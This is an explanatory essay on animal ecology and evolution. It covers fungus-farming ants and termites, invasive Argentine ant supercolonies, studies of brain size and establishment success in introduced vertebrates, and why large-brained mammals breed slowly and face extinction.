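Living leaves and dead wood are the largest stores of plant matter on land, but few animals can live on them. Leaves contain toxins and little protein, and wood is mostly cellulose and lignin, which are both hard to break down, especially lignin.

Leafcutter ants rely on a fungus to digest leaves. Large workers cut pieces of leaf and carry them home, and smaller ones clean the pieces, chew them to pulp, add droplets of their own faeces and plant tufts of fungus on top. The fungus breaks down the leaf and grows swollen tips, rich in fat and sugar, that the ants harvest for the larvae. The smallest workers weed out competing moulds, and in many species they also carry bacteria that produce antibiotics against a mould that attacks the garden. According to *Arthropod-Microbiota Integration*, the gardens of at least eight species contain bacteria that draw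 nitrogen, which leaves lack, from the air. When a young queen leaves to found a colony, she carries a pellet of fungus in a pouch in her mouth.

Many termites carry their digesters inside them. They grind wood into fine particles, and single-celled protists in the hindgut swallow the particles and ferment the cellulose. For each unit of glucose the protists release two molecules of acetate along with hydrogen and carbon dioxide:

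C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 H₂O → 2 CH₃COOH + 2 CO₂ + 4 H₂

Bacteria combine the hydrogen and carbon dioxide into a third acetate, and the termite absorbs all three as its main fuel. Other microbes turn some of the hydrogen into methane. Gut bacteria also fix nitrogen, which is even scarcer in wood than in leaves. Each time a termite moults, it loses its gut lining and the protists with it, and has to take in new ones from a nestmate's hindgut. Termites evolved from wood-eating cockroaches, and this dependence gave those cockroaches a reason to stay together, which may have helped colony life begin. The largest termite family has lost the protists and relies on bacteria and its own enzymes. One branch of that family grows fungus gardens, as leafcutters do.

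Both systems gave the whole lineage a new food supply without any individual having to work anything out. They evolved by natural selection from existing habits, such as storing plant matter in the nest or eating a nestmate's droppings.

### Cheaper workers

If a colony can do all this with simple individuals, selection might be expected to reduce the resources that go into each one, including its brain. The evidence is mixed. Andre Riveros and colleagues reported in 2012 that among fungus-growing ants, species with larger colonies have workers with smaller brains for their head size. Sean O'Donnell's team found in 2015 that social wasps devote less of their brains to the mushroom bodies, the region most involved in learning and memory, than solitary wasps do. But in 2016 Frances Kamhi and colleagues found that weaver ants, which live in large colonies and build nests of leaves bound with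 silk, had larger brains and larger mushroom bodies than a species of *Formica* with simpler colonies. A comparison of two species proves little alone, but the other results do not settle the question either, since a wasp that hunts alone needs skills that a nest worker can do without. *Brain Size, Metabolism, and Social Evolution* likewise concludes that biologists do not yet understand well how the energy brains use relates to social life.

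The clearest evidence that larger colonies put fewer resources into each worker concerns cuticle, the insect's outer skeleton, which takes a lot of nitrogen to build. Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, used X-ray scans of 880 specimens, nearly all of them ants, to measure how much of each body is cuticle. Its share ranged from 6.6% of body volume in one species to 35% in another. Across 325 species, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry, those with larger colonies had a smaller share of cuticle.

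Thinner armour could lead to larger colonies, because a colony can produce more workers if each takes fewer resources. Larger colonies could also lead to thinner armour, because they protect their workers so well that the workers need less of it. A statistical comparison slightly favoured the first explanation, but the difference was too small to decide between them. Species with larger colonies tended to have somewhat larger workers, not smaller ones.

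Ant lineages with thin cuticles also diversified into new species faster (a correlation of about −0.34). The correlation was statistically significant for four of the team's six ways of calculating the diversification rate and narrowly missed significance for the other two. Colony size alone did not predict diversification in a sample of more than 1,600 species. One possible reason for the cuticle result is that ants with thin armour need less nitrogen and can live in poorer places. Diversification is closer to what Wilson called success than to dominance, since a lineage can produce many rare species. The results support the idea that needing fewer resources to build their bodies helped ants spread, but the team did not measure brains, so the study can't show whether brains also came to need fewer resources.

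### Ants and people in the same maze

Ants and humans are nearly the only animals that cooperate to carry loads much larger than themselves, so researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel could give both species the same problem. They built a T-shaped load and three chambers joined by two narrow slits, scaled to each species. The T fits through only if the carriers make a series of turns that aren't obvious.

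*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes the groups. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, working alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. Their load smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the last slit. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26, and pulled on handles fitted with force meters. Some groups could talk, while others wore masks and sunglasses and could communicate only by pulling.

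Ants did much better in large groups. Few single ants ever solved the puzzle. In the blog post *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, Giancotti estimates from the paper's charts that about half of small groups and all large groups eventually solved it. People gained little from working in groups. By the same estimates, about 60% of individuals solved the puzzle within 13 attempts, compared with about 75% of groups that could talk and only about 17% of groups that could not. These percentages are approximate, but their order matches the paper's own account.

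On average people did better than ants, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human solvers, so headlines about ants beating people overstate the result. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, told the magazine Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a big group of ants does. The interesting difference is how ability changes with group size.

Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simple model. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. In a small group, a single newcomer can change the load's course, so it wanders and gets stuck. In a large group, the load keeps going, slides along any wall it hits, and often reaches the opening that way. Its steady motion works as a short-term memory, although no ant remembers any of the route. The earlier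 paper *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) found that when an obstacle blocks the direct way home, some ants pull towards the nest while others follow the load's motion, which makes the load swing from side to side and carries it round the obstacle.

People, in contrast, understood how the problem was structured and tried fewer moves that could not work. When they could not talk, each tended to pull the way the others seemed likely to pull, and the groups quickly settled on the obvious move, which was usually wrong.

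The experiment shows that a group can solve a problem its members cannot. It is weaker evidence that an ant colony is intelligent in the sense used for individuals, meaning able to solve new problems. The researchers assume that the ants follow the same rules whatever the geometry, and crazy ants already haul food past obstacles in nature. A problem that the ants' ancestors never faced would be a better test of general ability, but it would be hard to find one that both a colony and a single ant could attempt.

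### How colonies change, and what happens when people move them

A colony can learn where food is, but its methods change mainly by genetic evolution, and it passes on improvements mostly through the genes of its queens and males. Ants have farmed fungus for more than 50 million years, and the ancestors of leafcutters grew it on dead plant scraps for tens of millions of years before their descendants began to use fresh leaves on a large scale.

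Because change was slow, other species had time to adapt to ants. Schultheiss and colleagues note that anteaters, aardvarks, pangolins and echidnas independently evolved to eat them on different continents. Other insects and spiders evolved to look like ants, which deters predators, and many plants evolved seeds that ants carry off and bury.

Species that suddenly encounter a new ant, such as the Argentine ant, have no such time. *Linepithema humile* is a small brown ant from the Paraná river basin in South America that has spread around the world in cargo since the nineteenth century. In its home range, colonies extend over tens or hundreds of metres and fight their neighbours. Abroad, ants from nests hundreds of kilometres apart accept each other as nestmates. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* uses the term "supercolonies" for massive ant colonies with many queens. The largest Argentine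 ant supercolony runs for about 6,000 kilometres along the coast of southern Europe.

Ants recognise nestmates by a partly inherited mixture of waxy chemicals on the cuticle. One explanation for supercolonies is that the few founders of each foreign population carried little genetic variety, so their descendants all smell alike. Another is that a single native colony kept growing, without losing genetic variety, once it had no neighbours of its own species to stop it. Either way, the ants no longer lose workers in border fights. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, David Holway and colleagues compared pairs of nests that fought with pairs that did not, and the peaceful pairs lost fewer workers, collected more food and raised more young.

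Argentine ant nests don't fight one another, which allows the species to reach enormous numbers. Its workers find food quickly and recruit so many nestmates that native ants rarely keep a bait. An Argentine worker often does no better than a native one in a single fight, but she seldom fights alone. Holway found in field studies in California that most native ants disappeared from invaded ground. Coast horned lizards also decline where they lose the larger native ants that they eat. In South Africa, some native shrubs need ants to bury their seeds, and Argentine ants leave the seeds on the surface, where rodents eat them. The Argentine ant is dominant in the sense that it can determine which other species persist within a few decades, and none of the explanations for this requires a more intelligent worker. It does need ships to spread over long distances, because a queen cannot found a colony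 without workers and new nests spread on foot by perhaps a hundred metres a year.

Based on Hamilton's rule, many biologists expect supercolonies to decay over evolutionary time. Workers in a supercolony raise young that are hardly more related to them than other Argentine ants in the region are, so selection no longer favours workers that help over those that lay their own eggs or rear more queens. Some supercolonies have already collapsed, though nobody fully understands why. In New Zealand, researchers who returned to previously infested sites found that the ants had vanished from about 40% of them without any control effort, and that native ants had begun to come back.

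## Whether larger brains help invasive species

Ships carried the Argentine ant around the world by accident, but people have also deliberately released many animals abroad to hunt them, farm them or enjoy their song. Some of these populations died out within a few years and others still exist. Ecologists treat records of these releases as a natural experiment, since it would be unethical to release hundreds of species just to see which survive.

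The experiment suits the question of whether the more intelligent of two similar species usually does better. It also separates cause from effect better than comparing species where they live now. If large-brained animals are common in some habitat, large brains may have helped them move in, or living there may have enlarged their brains over many generations. A released population usually survives or dies out too quickly for its brain to evolve much, so its brain size is unlikely to be a result of living there.

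According to the brain size–environmental change hypothesis, animals with large brains for their body size can change their behaviour more readily, for example by trying unfamiliar food or learning to avoid a new predator, and so survive better in places where their ancestors never lived.

### How researchers compare introductions

Researchers score each introduction as a success if it led to a self-sustaining population and as a failure otherwise. They then fit a model that, in outline, is

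ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁B + b₂M + b₃N + region + ancestry

Here p is the probability of establishment, B is relative brain size, M is body size and N measures the number of animals released. The left side is the log-odds of establishment, which is 0 when the probability is 50% and about 1.4 when it is 80%. Each coefficient b is the change in log-odds when its variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

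Relative brain size is usually measured as a residual, the logarithm of actual brain mass minus the logarithm of the brain mass expected for the animal's body size. A brain 50% heavier than expected has a residual of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The other terms control for other explanations. Without N, large-brained species could look like good colonists because people released more of them. The region terms account for some places being easier to colonise. The species, family and order terms allow introductions of the same or related species to have similar outcomes, so that forty releases of one deer species do not count as forty independent tests.

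### Birds and mammals

The first test, Sol and Lefebvre's *Behavioural flexibility predicts invasion success in birds introduced to New Zealand* (2000), found that successful species tended to have larger relative brains and more recorded feeding innovations in the wild. In 2005, Daniel Sol and others extended the test to 645 introductions of 195 bird species around the world. Relative brain size and a tendency to innovate again predicted success, with brain size doing so even after they allowed for the number of birds released. Innovation is a more direct measure of intelligence than brain size, though the number of recorded innovations depends on how closely people watch each species.

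*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) examined releases of mammals onto islands or into states outside their native range. It excluded releases from the previous 20 years, those with an unclear outcome and those with no record of how many animals people released. The remaining releases covered 100 species, 66 of which had published brain measurements. The mammals established themselves in 343 of 446 attempts (77%). Species with larger brains for their body size did so more often (P = 0.029), and the relationship became clearer after allowing for the number of animals released and the variety of habitats the species uses in its native range (P = 0.005).

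In that second model, the coefficient for relative brain size is 1.94, with a standard error of 0.64. The paper does not give the base of its logarithms. With natural logarithms, a brain 50% heavier than expected would multiply the odds of success by about 2.2, raising a 77% chance to 88%. With base 10, it would multiply the odds by about 1.4, raising the chance to 82%. Either advantage would be useful, but small-brained mammals would still succeed most of the time.

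Absolute brain mass, by contrast, had no detectable effect (P = 0.84). This makes the result harder to interpret as being about intelligence, because among non-human primates absolute brain size predicts performance on cognitive tests better than relative size does. The mammals' advantage may come from something else associated with having a large brain for their body size. Sol and colleagues favour behavioural flexibility as the explanation and cite studies linking it to brain measures in primates and bats, but they did not measure flexibility in the introduced mammals.

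People also chose which species to move. This choice probably didn't favour large brains, since introduced mammals have brains of about the usual size for their bodies, but whole groups of mammals are missing from the sample. Some failed releases may be missing too, because a population that vanished within a year may have left no record. These missing records would bias the result only if observers missed the failures of large-brained species more often than those of small-brained ones, which is possible if people take more interest in clever animals.

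### Amphibians and reptiles

Amphibians and reptiles have smaller forebrains than birds and mammals, so Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, used them to test whether the pattern holds beyond the animals usually thought intelligent. They had brain measurements for 72 species that had been introduced 561 times in total, and they let the effect of brain size differ between seven large regions. They also controlled for the number of separate introduction attempts in each place, their measure of introduction effort.

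The multipliers below show how much the odds of success change for a brain 50% heavier than expected, assuming natural logarithms:

| Region | Slope for relative brain size | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa south of the Sahara | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Central and South America | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Oceania (Pacific islands) | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| North America | 0.65 | 1.3 |
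| Europe, North Africa and northern Asia | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Australasia | −1.4 | 0.6 |

Six of the seven slopes are positive, but the uncertainty ranges for Africa, southern Asia and Oceania include zero. The records contain only one failed introduction for southern Asia and two for Africa, too few to show much about what separates failures from successes. The slope for Europe and northern Asia is nearly flat. Families with larger brains on average also did better (P = 0.002), although only 16 families had enough data.

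In Australasia, the smaller-brained species were the better colonists. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there is too scarce to support an organ that uses a lot of energy, and note that rodents and birds that reached Australia long ago evolved to have fewer young. They offered this explanation after seeing the result and did not compare food supplies between regions, though it is a reasonable guess. They are also cautious about what large brains do in the other six regions. Amphibians and reptiles lack a direct equivalent of the mammalian forebrain, so a larger brain may give them sharper senses or better coordination but little extra ability to learn.

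### Fishes, parrots and two lizards

The bird results prompted the ecologist John Drake to test fishes. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*, he analysed 39 introduced species and found that parental investment and fecundity predicted whether a species became established, while brain size did not. A news release from his university, the University of Georgia, reports that fishes that bear live young or guard their eggs did better than those that abandon their eggs. Guarding may protect the young when an unfamiliar river is most dangerous to them. The study suggests that parental care matters more than brain size, but a sample of 39 species could easily miss an effect as modest as the one in mammals.

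Parrots seem a better place to look for an effect of intelligence, but a 2023 study found none there either. Dickinson, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success in Establishing Thriving Naturalized Populations*, used birdwatchers' records from the contiguous United States, which has no surviving native parrots. They found 73 species, nearly all descended from escaped or released pets, and 25 of these were breeding. Neither brain size (P = 0.34) nor body mass (P = 0.38) predicted which species bred. Related species tended to have similar outcomes (P = 0.007), and cockatoos did badly.

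Dickinson and colleagues still credit the success of parrots partly to intelligence, because parrots as a group are clever compared with other birds. Their null result does not contradict this, since all 73 species may have brains large enough to cope with a city, in which case a slightly larger brain would not help. But comparing parrots with one another cannot support the idea either. That would require comparing them with less intelligent birds that escaped in similar numbers. They also describe their analysis of which groups establish populations as cursory, partly because it leaves out how long ago people first saw each species and how many birds founded each population.

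All these studies use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. Bezzina, Amiel and Shine (2014), in *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, tested learning directly in two small Australian skinks. *Lampropholis delicata* has established itself in New Zealand, Hawaii and Lord Howe Island, while *L. guichenoti* has no populations abroad. The two live side by side in Sydney's suburbs, eat similar food and lay similar numbers of eggs. Inspectors in New Zealand have intercepted both in cargo, so both have had chances to invade.

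The researchers put 16 lizards of each species through a Y-shaped maze once a day for 15 days. They placed a cricket at the end of one arm, always the same arm for a given lizard. Both species reached it faster as the days passed, and the non-invasive species was quicker throughout. Neither species became any more likely to turn the correct way (P = 0.99). The lizards got faster because they froze for less time. The invasive species froze more, and once the team allowed for time spent motionless, the difference in speed between the species disappeared.

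No lizard learned the maze, so the test cannot show which species learns better. The open maze may also have frightened *L. delicata*, which prefers cover. Still, the result did not support the prediction that *L. delicata*, the invader, would be the better learner. Earlier work had found that *L. delicata* explores more and also hides more, which might help it board ships and survive voyages even if it is no more intelligent.

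### Release numbers and breeding rate

The number of animals released matters because small populations can die out through bad luck alone. Suppose each animal has young at a rate b and dies at a lower rate d, and that no animal affects another's chances. In the simplest model of this kind, which ignores the need to find a mate, the chance that a population founded by N animals survives is

1 − (d/b)^N

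If deaths run at 95% of births, two founders have a 10% chance of leaving a lasting population and fifty have a 92% chance. Now suppose that quicker learning cuts the death rate by 5%:

| Animals released | Chance of survival | Chance with 5% fewer deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 64% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% |

In this invented example, the lower death rate helps exactly as much as releasing twice as many animals would. Raising the birth rate by about 5% would have the same effect. Learning helps least when people release many animals, because they would probably have survived anyway. Where deaths outnumber births, every population eventually dies out, however many founders it has. Flexible behaviour could make the greatest difference there if it lets the animals find a food that brings births above deaths. Sol and colleagues argue that large brains could help in both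 ways, and cite evidence that large-brained birds die at lower rates.

In the mammal data, the number of animals released was the clearest predictor. Its F-statistic, which measures how far an effect stands out from random variation, was 15.6, compared with 9.2 for relative brain size. F-statistics don't directly measure the size of an effect. Both effects appeared in the same model, so the brain result is not just a side effect of larger releases. The annual number of offspring had no detectable influence (P = 0.65).

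That last result is surprising, because other research on alien mammals finds that each stage of invasion favours species that breed faster. Part of the explanation may be that people mostly transport fast breeders, so fecundity varies less among the species they release and its effect on establishment is harder to see.

Intelligence can also increase the number of animals released if people prefer clever pets. Dickinson and colleagues note that buyers want parrots partly for their intelligence. International traders moved more than 16 million parrots between 1975 and 2016, and five of the ten most traded genera now have well-established populations in the United States. Parrots may therefore become established in Florida because people buy clever birds and repeatedly lose them, even if the birds' intelligence doesn't help them find food there.

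### Island birds

The findings for birds that reached remote islands without human help differ from those for introductions. In *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, Sayol, Downing and colleagues (2018) compared 110 species found only on oceanic islands with 1,821 other bird species. The island birds had larger brains for their body size, even when the team compared each species with its closest mainland relative.

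The team then reconstructed the brain sizes of ancestors from the family tree of birds. Ancestors that went on to colonise islands had brains no larger, within the margin of error, than ancestors that stayed on the continents, so the enlargement came after colonisation. Large-brained families, such as crows and parrots, were also no more likely to have island species than small-brained ones, such as pigeons and rails. The best-supported explanation was that food supplies on islands vary more from year to year and the birds cannot easily leave, so natural selection favours those that can switch foods. Slower development on islands also seemed to contribute.

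This does not overturn the results for introductions, because people carry introduced birds across the sea. Birds that colonise an island on their own must fly there, and for that strong wings matter more than a flexible diet. Sayol and colleagues also counted only island species that live nowhere else, so they missed mainland species that colonised an island without becoming a new species. Their study does show that an association between brain size and a habitat can arise entirely after arrival.

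Large brains may sometimes evolve after birds colonise a habitat rather than before. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) found that birds whose ranges have more variable plant growth have larger brains relative to body size. Its reconstructions were consistent with larger brains evolving after the birds moved into these ranges, but could not exclude the opposite order. According to Birding Wire, the biologists Fristoe and Botero concluded that birds that already had large brains were more likely to colonise variable habitats. Some birds also live in variable habitats with small brains. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (2019) gives the example of grouse, which stay all year in harsh northern habitats.

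Island life does not always enlarge the brain. *How to behave when marooned* (Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues, 2022) lists several island mammals with smaller brains for their body size than their mainland relatives, including the extinct dwarf hippos of Madagascar. The review describes the evidence on island cognition as circumstantial and very mixed.

### Birds moving into cities

A new city is also an unfamiliar environment, and birds move into it without being introduced by people. In *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size*, Carrete and Tella (2011) studied a recently founded South American city. They drove towards birds in the surrounding countryside and recorded how close the car came before each bird fled, then compared 42 species by how far they had moved into town.

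Bird species with larger relative brains were more successful urban invaders. So were species whose individuals varied more in how close they let a car come before fleeing, though the species' average distance made no difference. If two species both flee at 30 metres on average, the one whose members range from 5 to 55 metres has a few individuals that could live in a city, while the one whose members all flee at 30 metres has none. In all 20 species that lived in both the city and the country, the city birds let cars come closer.

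When Carrete and Tella put brain size and variability into one model, variability remained a predictor (P = 0.049) but brain size did not (P = 0.86). They favor the explanation that large-brained species vary more in boldness and that the bold individuals move into town. Burrowing owls in the area kept much the same flight distance from one test to the next, which suggests that city birds were already tame when they arrived and did not learn to be. Under this explanation, no individual has to solve a new problem. But the model included only 21 species, and it is hard to separate the effects of two such closely related predictors in a sample that small.

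### Establishing, spreading and displacing native species

Establishment is easier to achieve than ecological dominance in any of its senses. These studies count a few hundred parrots breeding in a warm suburb as a success, just as they do a species that covers a continent. Dickinson and colleagues distinguish exotic species, which people have introduced, from naturalised ones, which sustain themselves, and invasive ones, which spread rapidly and harm ecosystems. The studies of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles examine which exotic species become naturalised, and they show an advantage for large brains only at that step.

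The traits that help a species colonise a new area can differ from those that help it spread. *Species traits predict stream-fish invaders in an Appalachian (USA) river basin* found that fishes colonised more successfully if they had been there longer, fed on the stream bed or spawned in nests. Fishes that tolerated warmer water then spread more successfully. Producing few, well-tended young was the only trait that helped with both. The study detected no effect of the number of fish released, although release numbers are the most dependable predictor of establishment in land vertebrates.

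An introduced species can survive without displacing native ones. The naturalised parrots of the United States have large brains and may compete with native birds, but Dickinson and colleagues describe the effects as minor so far. The Argentine ant displaces most native ants without needing cleverer workers. Testing whether intelligence helps invaders displace other species would require comparing how many native species each invader had driven out, and the introduction studies recorded only whether the newcomers survived.

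## Why most intelligent animals never became dominant

Records of species introductions suggest that larger-brained animals are somewhat more likely to survive in a new place than their smaller-brained relatives. That advantage has rarely led to dominance. The animals that do best on tests of learning and problem-solving are mostly uncommon, and some are close to extinction.

### Five groups of intelligent animals

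*What's so great about human intelligence?* (Gregg, 2022) describes experiments in which chimpanzees noticed that a rival could not see a piece of food and quietly took it. Yet the Red List, the international register of threatened species, classes all seven species of great ape, the closest living relatives of humans, as endangered or critically endangered. Together they probably number fewer than a million. Wild adults can live past 50, but *Evolutionary Demography of the Great Apes* (Emery Thompson and Sabbi, 2024) reports that between 25% and more than 80% of wild apes die before they can breed, depending on the population. The causes of these early deaths include leopards, Ebola and poachers.

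Elephants cooperate in ways that require some grasp of what a partner is doing. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik's team in Thailand set up a table of food that moved only if two elephants pulled opposite ends of a rope at the same time, and elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a late partner. Yet all three elephant species are endangered or critically endangered, with about 415,000 elephants in Africa by a 2016 estimate and perhaps 50,000 in Asia. A female carries each calf for 22 months and usually has one every four or five years, so herds recover slowly from ivory hunting.

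Toothed whales include dolphins, orcas, sperm whales and porpoises. In the 1980s Louis Herman taught bottlenose dolphins an artificial language, and they responded correctly to new sentences in which word order changed the meaning. Toothed whale species vary widely in number. Hal Whitehead and Megan Shin estimated in 2022 that about 850,000 sperm whales remain, down from about two million before whaling. The vaquita, a small Mexican porpoise, is down to about ten animals because it drowns in fishing nets.

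Crows and parrots have cognitive abilities comparable to those of chimpanzees, although their brains weigh 1–25 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400 (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2023, *Why birds are smart*). This is partly because their neurons are small and tightly packed. *Bird brains* reports that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. Some crows are abundant, but more than a quarter of the roughly 400 parrot species are threatened, mostly by trapping and forest loss.

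Octopuses evolved large brains separately from vertebrates. In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues reported that veined octopuses in Indonesia carry coconut shell halves along the seabed and later assemble them into a shelter. The common octopus is not threatened, and fisheries land several hundred thousand tonnes of octopus a year. Most octopuses live only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch.

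### What a brain costs

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, estimate that the human brain accounts for 20–25% of resting energy use, and more than 60% in newborns. An animal cannot reduce its brain's energy use during a famine without risking permanent damage. A species that evolves a larger brain therefore needs a steady supply of extra energy, or has to use less energy on something else.

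Limited feeding time may restrict how many brain neurons an animal can support. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that great apes, which eat raw food, do not have enough hours in the day to eat what they would need to support both a very large body and many more neurons. Cooking makes food easier to digest and may have removed this limit for human ancestors.

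The other way to support a large brain is to grow more slowly or have fewer young. When experimenters bred guppies for brain size, the large-brained lines had 19% fewer offspring than the small-brained ones. Among mammals whose young are born helpless, Isler and van Schaik find that species with larger brains tend to have smaller litters. In species that bear one well-developed infant at a time, they find that infants grow more slowly when the species has a larger brain.

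Mammals with larger brains live longer, but the extra breeding years do not make up for their slower reproduction. *Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?* (Isler and Van Schaik, 2008) reports that their maximum rate of population increase, r_max, is still lower than that of mammals with smaller brains.

### From breeding rate to doubling time

A short calculation shows how large the difference in r_max can be. In a growing population, this year's breeding females are last year's survivors plus the daughters who have just reached breeding age. If the population grows at a steady rate r, then

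1 = S e^(−r) + j b e^(−αr)

where S is the chance that an adult female survives one unit of time, b is the number of daughters she has in that time, j is the chance that a daughter survives to breed and α is the age at first birth. The exponential terms appear because the population was smaller when those survivors and daughters were counted or born.

Wild chimpanzees first give birth at about 14 and then have one infant roughly every five and a half years. Half of the infants are female. The example assumes good conditions, with 2% of adults dying each year, a rate Emery Thompson and Sabbi report for bonobos in a stable period. The mouse figures are round numbers for a population with plenty of food.

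| | Chimpanzee | House mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age at first birth (α) | 14 years | 2 months |
| Daughters per female (b) | 0.09 a year | 3 a month |
| Daughters surviving to breed (j) | 75% | 50% |
| Adult survival (S) | 98% a year | 80% a month |
| Growth rate (r) | 0.027 a year | 0.52 a month |
| Doubling time (ln 2 / r) | 25 years | 40 days |

The mice double about 230 times as fast and can withstand far heavier losses. In this model the chimpanzee population starts to shrink once about 7% of adults die each year, or if four in five young die before breeding, which is within the range observed in the wild. The mouse population would keep growing even if every female died after her first litter.

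Wildlife managers use maximum population growth rates to decide how many animals they can remove. In *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals*, Hone, Duncan and Forsyth estimate an r_max of 0.6 a year for the Tasmanian devil, and calculate that losing more than 34% of the animals each year would drive it extinct. The r_max estimate is rough, with an upper limit of 2.39, but the loss a species can sustain falls steeply as its age at first breeding rises.

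Isler and van Schaik conclude that each lineage has a "grey ceiling", a brain size above which populations grow too slowly to recover from a drought, epidemic or other crash before the next one. They tentatively put the ceiling for an animal that lives as apes do at 600–700 cubic centimetres, well above a chimpanzee's brain and about half the size of a human's. The ceiling differs between lineages. An elephant's brain is more than ten times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, yet a protected herd can grow by up to about 7% a year and double in ten years.

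Body size complicates the argument, because large animals have large brains and also breed slowly. *Relationship among body mass, metabolic rate and the intrinsic rate* compared 44 mammals and found that r_max falls with body mass to the power of about −0.26, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy grows about eleven times more slowly. Isler and van Schaik attribute this pattern to brain size. But brain and body mass are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate statistically, and in Isler and van Schaik's models the two had opposite effects on population growth. Brain mass also varies less than body mass within a species, and regressions tend to favour the trait that is measured more precisely. The trade-off seems well supported, because the guppy experiment changed brain size directly. It is less clear how much of elephants' slow breeding comes from their brains and how much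 from their bodies.

### Sharing the care of young

A mother who has help does not have to provide everything a large-brained infant needs by herself. In mammals whose groups cooperate to raise young, and in most birds that feed helpless chicks in the nest, Isler and van Schaik found no steep fall in the maximum rate of population growth (r_max) as brain size rises. They think this explains why large brains have evolved so often in birds, where two parents usually feed the chicks. *Clever birds need caring parents* (2023), from the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, describes research on 1,176 bird species that also identified parental care as a key factor in brain size.

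Animals that get help raising their young don't always have larger brains. Studies of the crow family and of cichlid fishes found no link between brain size and cooperative breeding. Nonhuman primates that get help with their young have smaller brains than those that don't, and use the help to breed faster. Isler and van Schaik suggest that this is because the helpers mostly carry infants and provide little food, and because much of a primate's brain growth happens in the womb, where helpers can contribute little.

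Human foragers have much larger brains than chimpanzees and their children grow more slowly, but women give birth at shorter intervals than other great apes do. Relatives and other group members feed both mother and child. Forager populations without modern medicine typically grow by more than 1% a year. Davison and Gurven (2021) describe wild chimpanzee populations as typically shrinking, though some grow in good conditions.

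### Larger brains and extinction

If large brains slow breeding, large-brained species should be at greater risk when people start killing more of them. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) tested this on 474 species in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. They scored each species' extinction risk from 0 (least concern) to 4 (critically endangered) and used path analysis, in which researchers specify which traits could affect which others and then check whether the data fit. This method can separate a direct effect of brain size on risk from an effect through another trait, such as the length of pregnancy.

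Mammals with larger brains for their body size had longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Long pregnancies and late weaning were in turn associated with higher extinction risk. After allowing for these traits, there was no detectable direct effect of brain size on extinction risk in mammals overall, so there was no sign that intelligence offset the slower breeding. Among primates, larger brains were also directly associated with greater risk.

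The indirect effect held for the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, but not for the 40 species threatened by habitat loss alone. Only 11 of those 40 were in a seriously threatened category, which is too few to show much. Isler and van Schaik object to using path analysis on brain size and life history, because traits that evolve together affect each other in both directions. Their objection weakens the claim that large brains cause slow breeding more than it weakens the claim that species with both traits are at risk.

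In older extinctions, mammals with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer et al., 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed sharply and humans spread across the world. The survivors' brains were 83% larger than those of extinct species of the same body size. Much of that gap comes from differences between groups, since giant ground sloths and other small-brained groups in South America and Australia lost nearly all their large members. Accounting for ancestry reduced the gap to 14%, but brain size still helped predict which species survived.

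Flexible behaviour may have helped mammals avoid hunters with spears, but may do much less against guns, snares and logging. Eric Abelson's findings fit this explanation. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*, he found that larger brains lowered the odds of extinction for most carnivores over the past 40 million years, with little benefit for the largest tenth. Among mammals alive today, he found that species with larger relative brains were more likely to be endangered.

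In birds, a large brain does not seem to raise the risk of extinction today. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite a 2003 study that found no greater risk in large-brained birds, and suggest that shared care of chicks is the reason. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports that innovative birds, which tend to have larger brains, are at lower risk. A large brain therefore appears to be most dangerous in species where females raise their young alone and people kill the adults.

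### Hands, fire, short lives and hunting

Slow breeding cannot explain why octopuses never became dominant, because a common octopus lays tens of thousands of eggs or more. The reason may be that octopuses cannot pass on what they learn, since a mother lives only a year or two and never meets her young. Many fish eat octopuses, and good hiding places are limited, so laying more eggs does not necessarily produce more adults.

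Dolphins live for decades and their calves stay with them for years, but dolphins have no hands and cannot make fire under water. Even a dolphin with a human mind could not cook or smelt metal. This may be enough to rule out anything like human technology in the sea. It does not explain why the great apes, which have hands and live on land, have not developed much technology. Elephants have not done so either, though they can pick up a coin or tear down a branch with their trunks.

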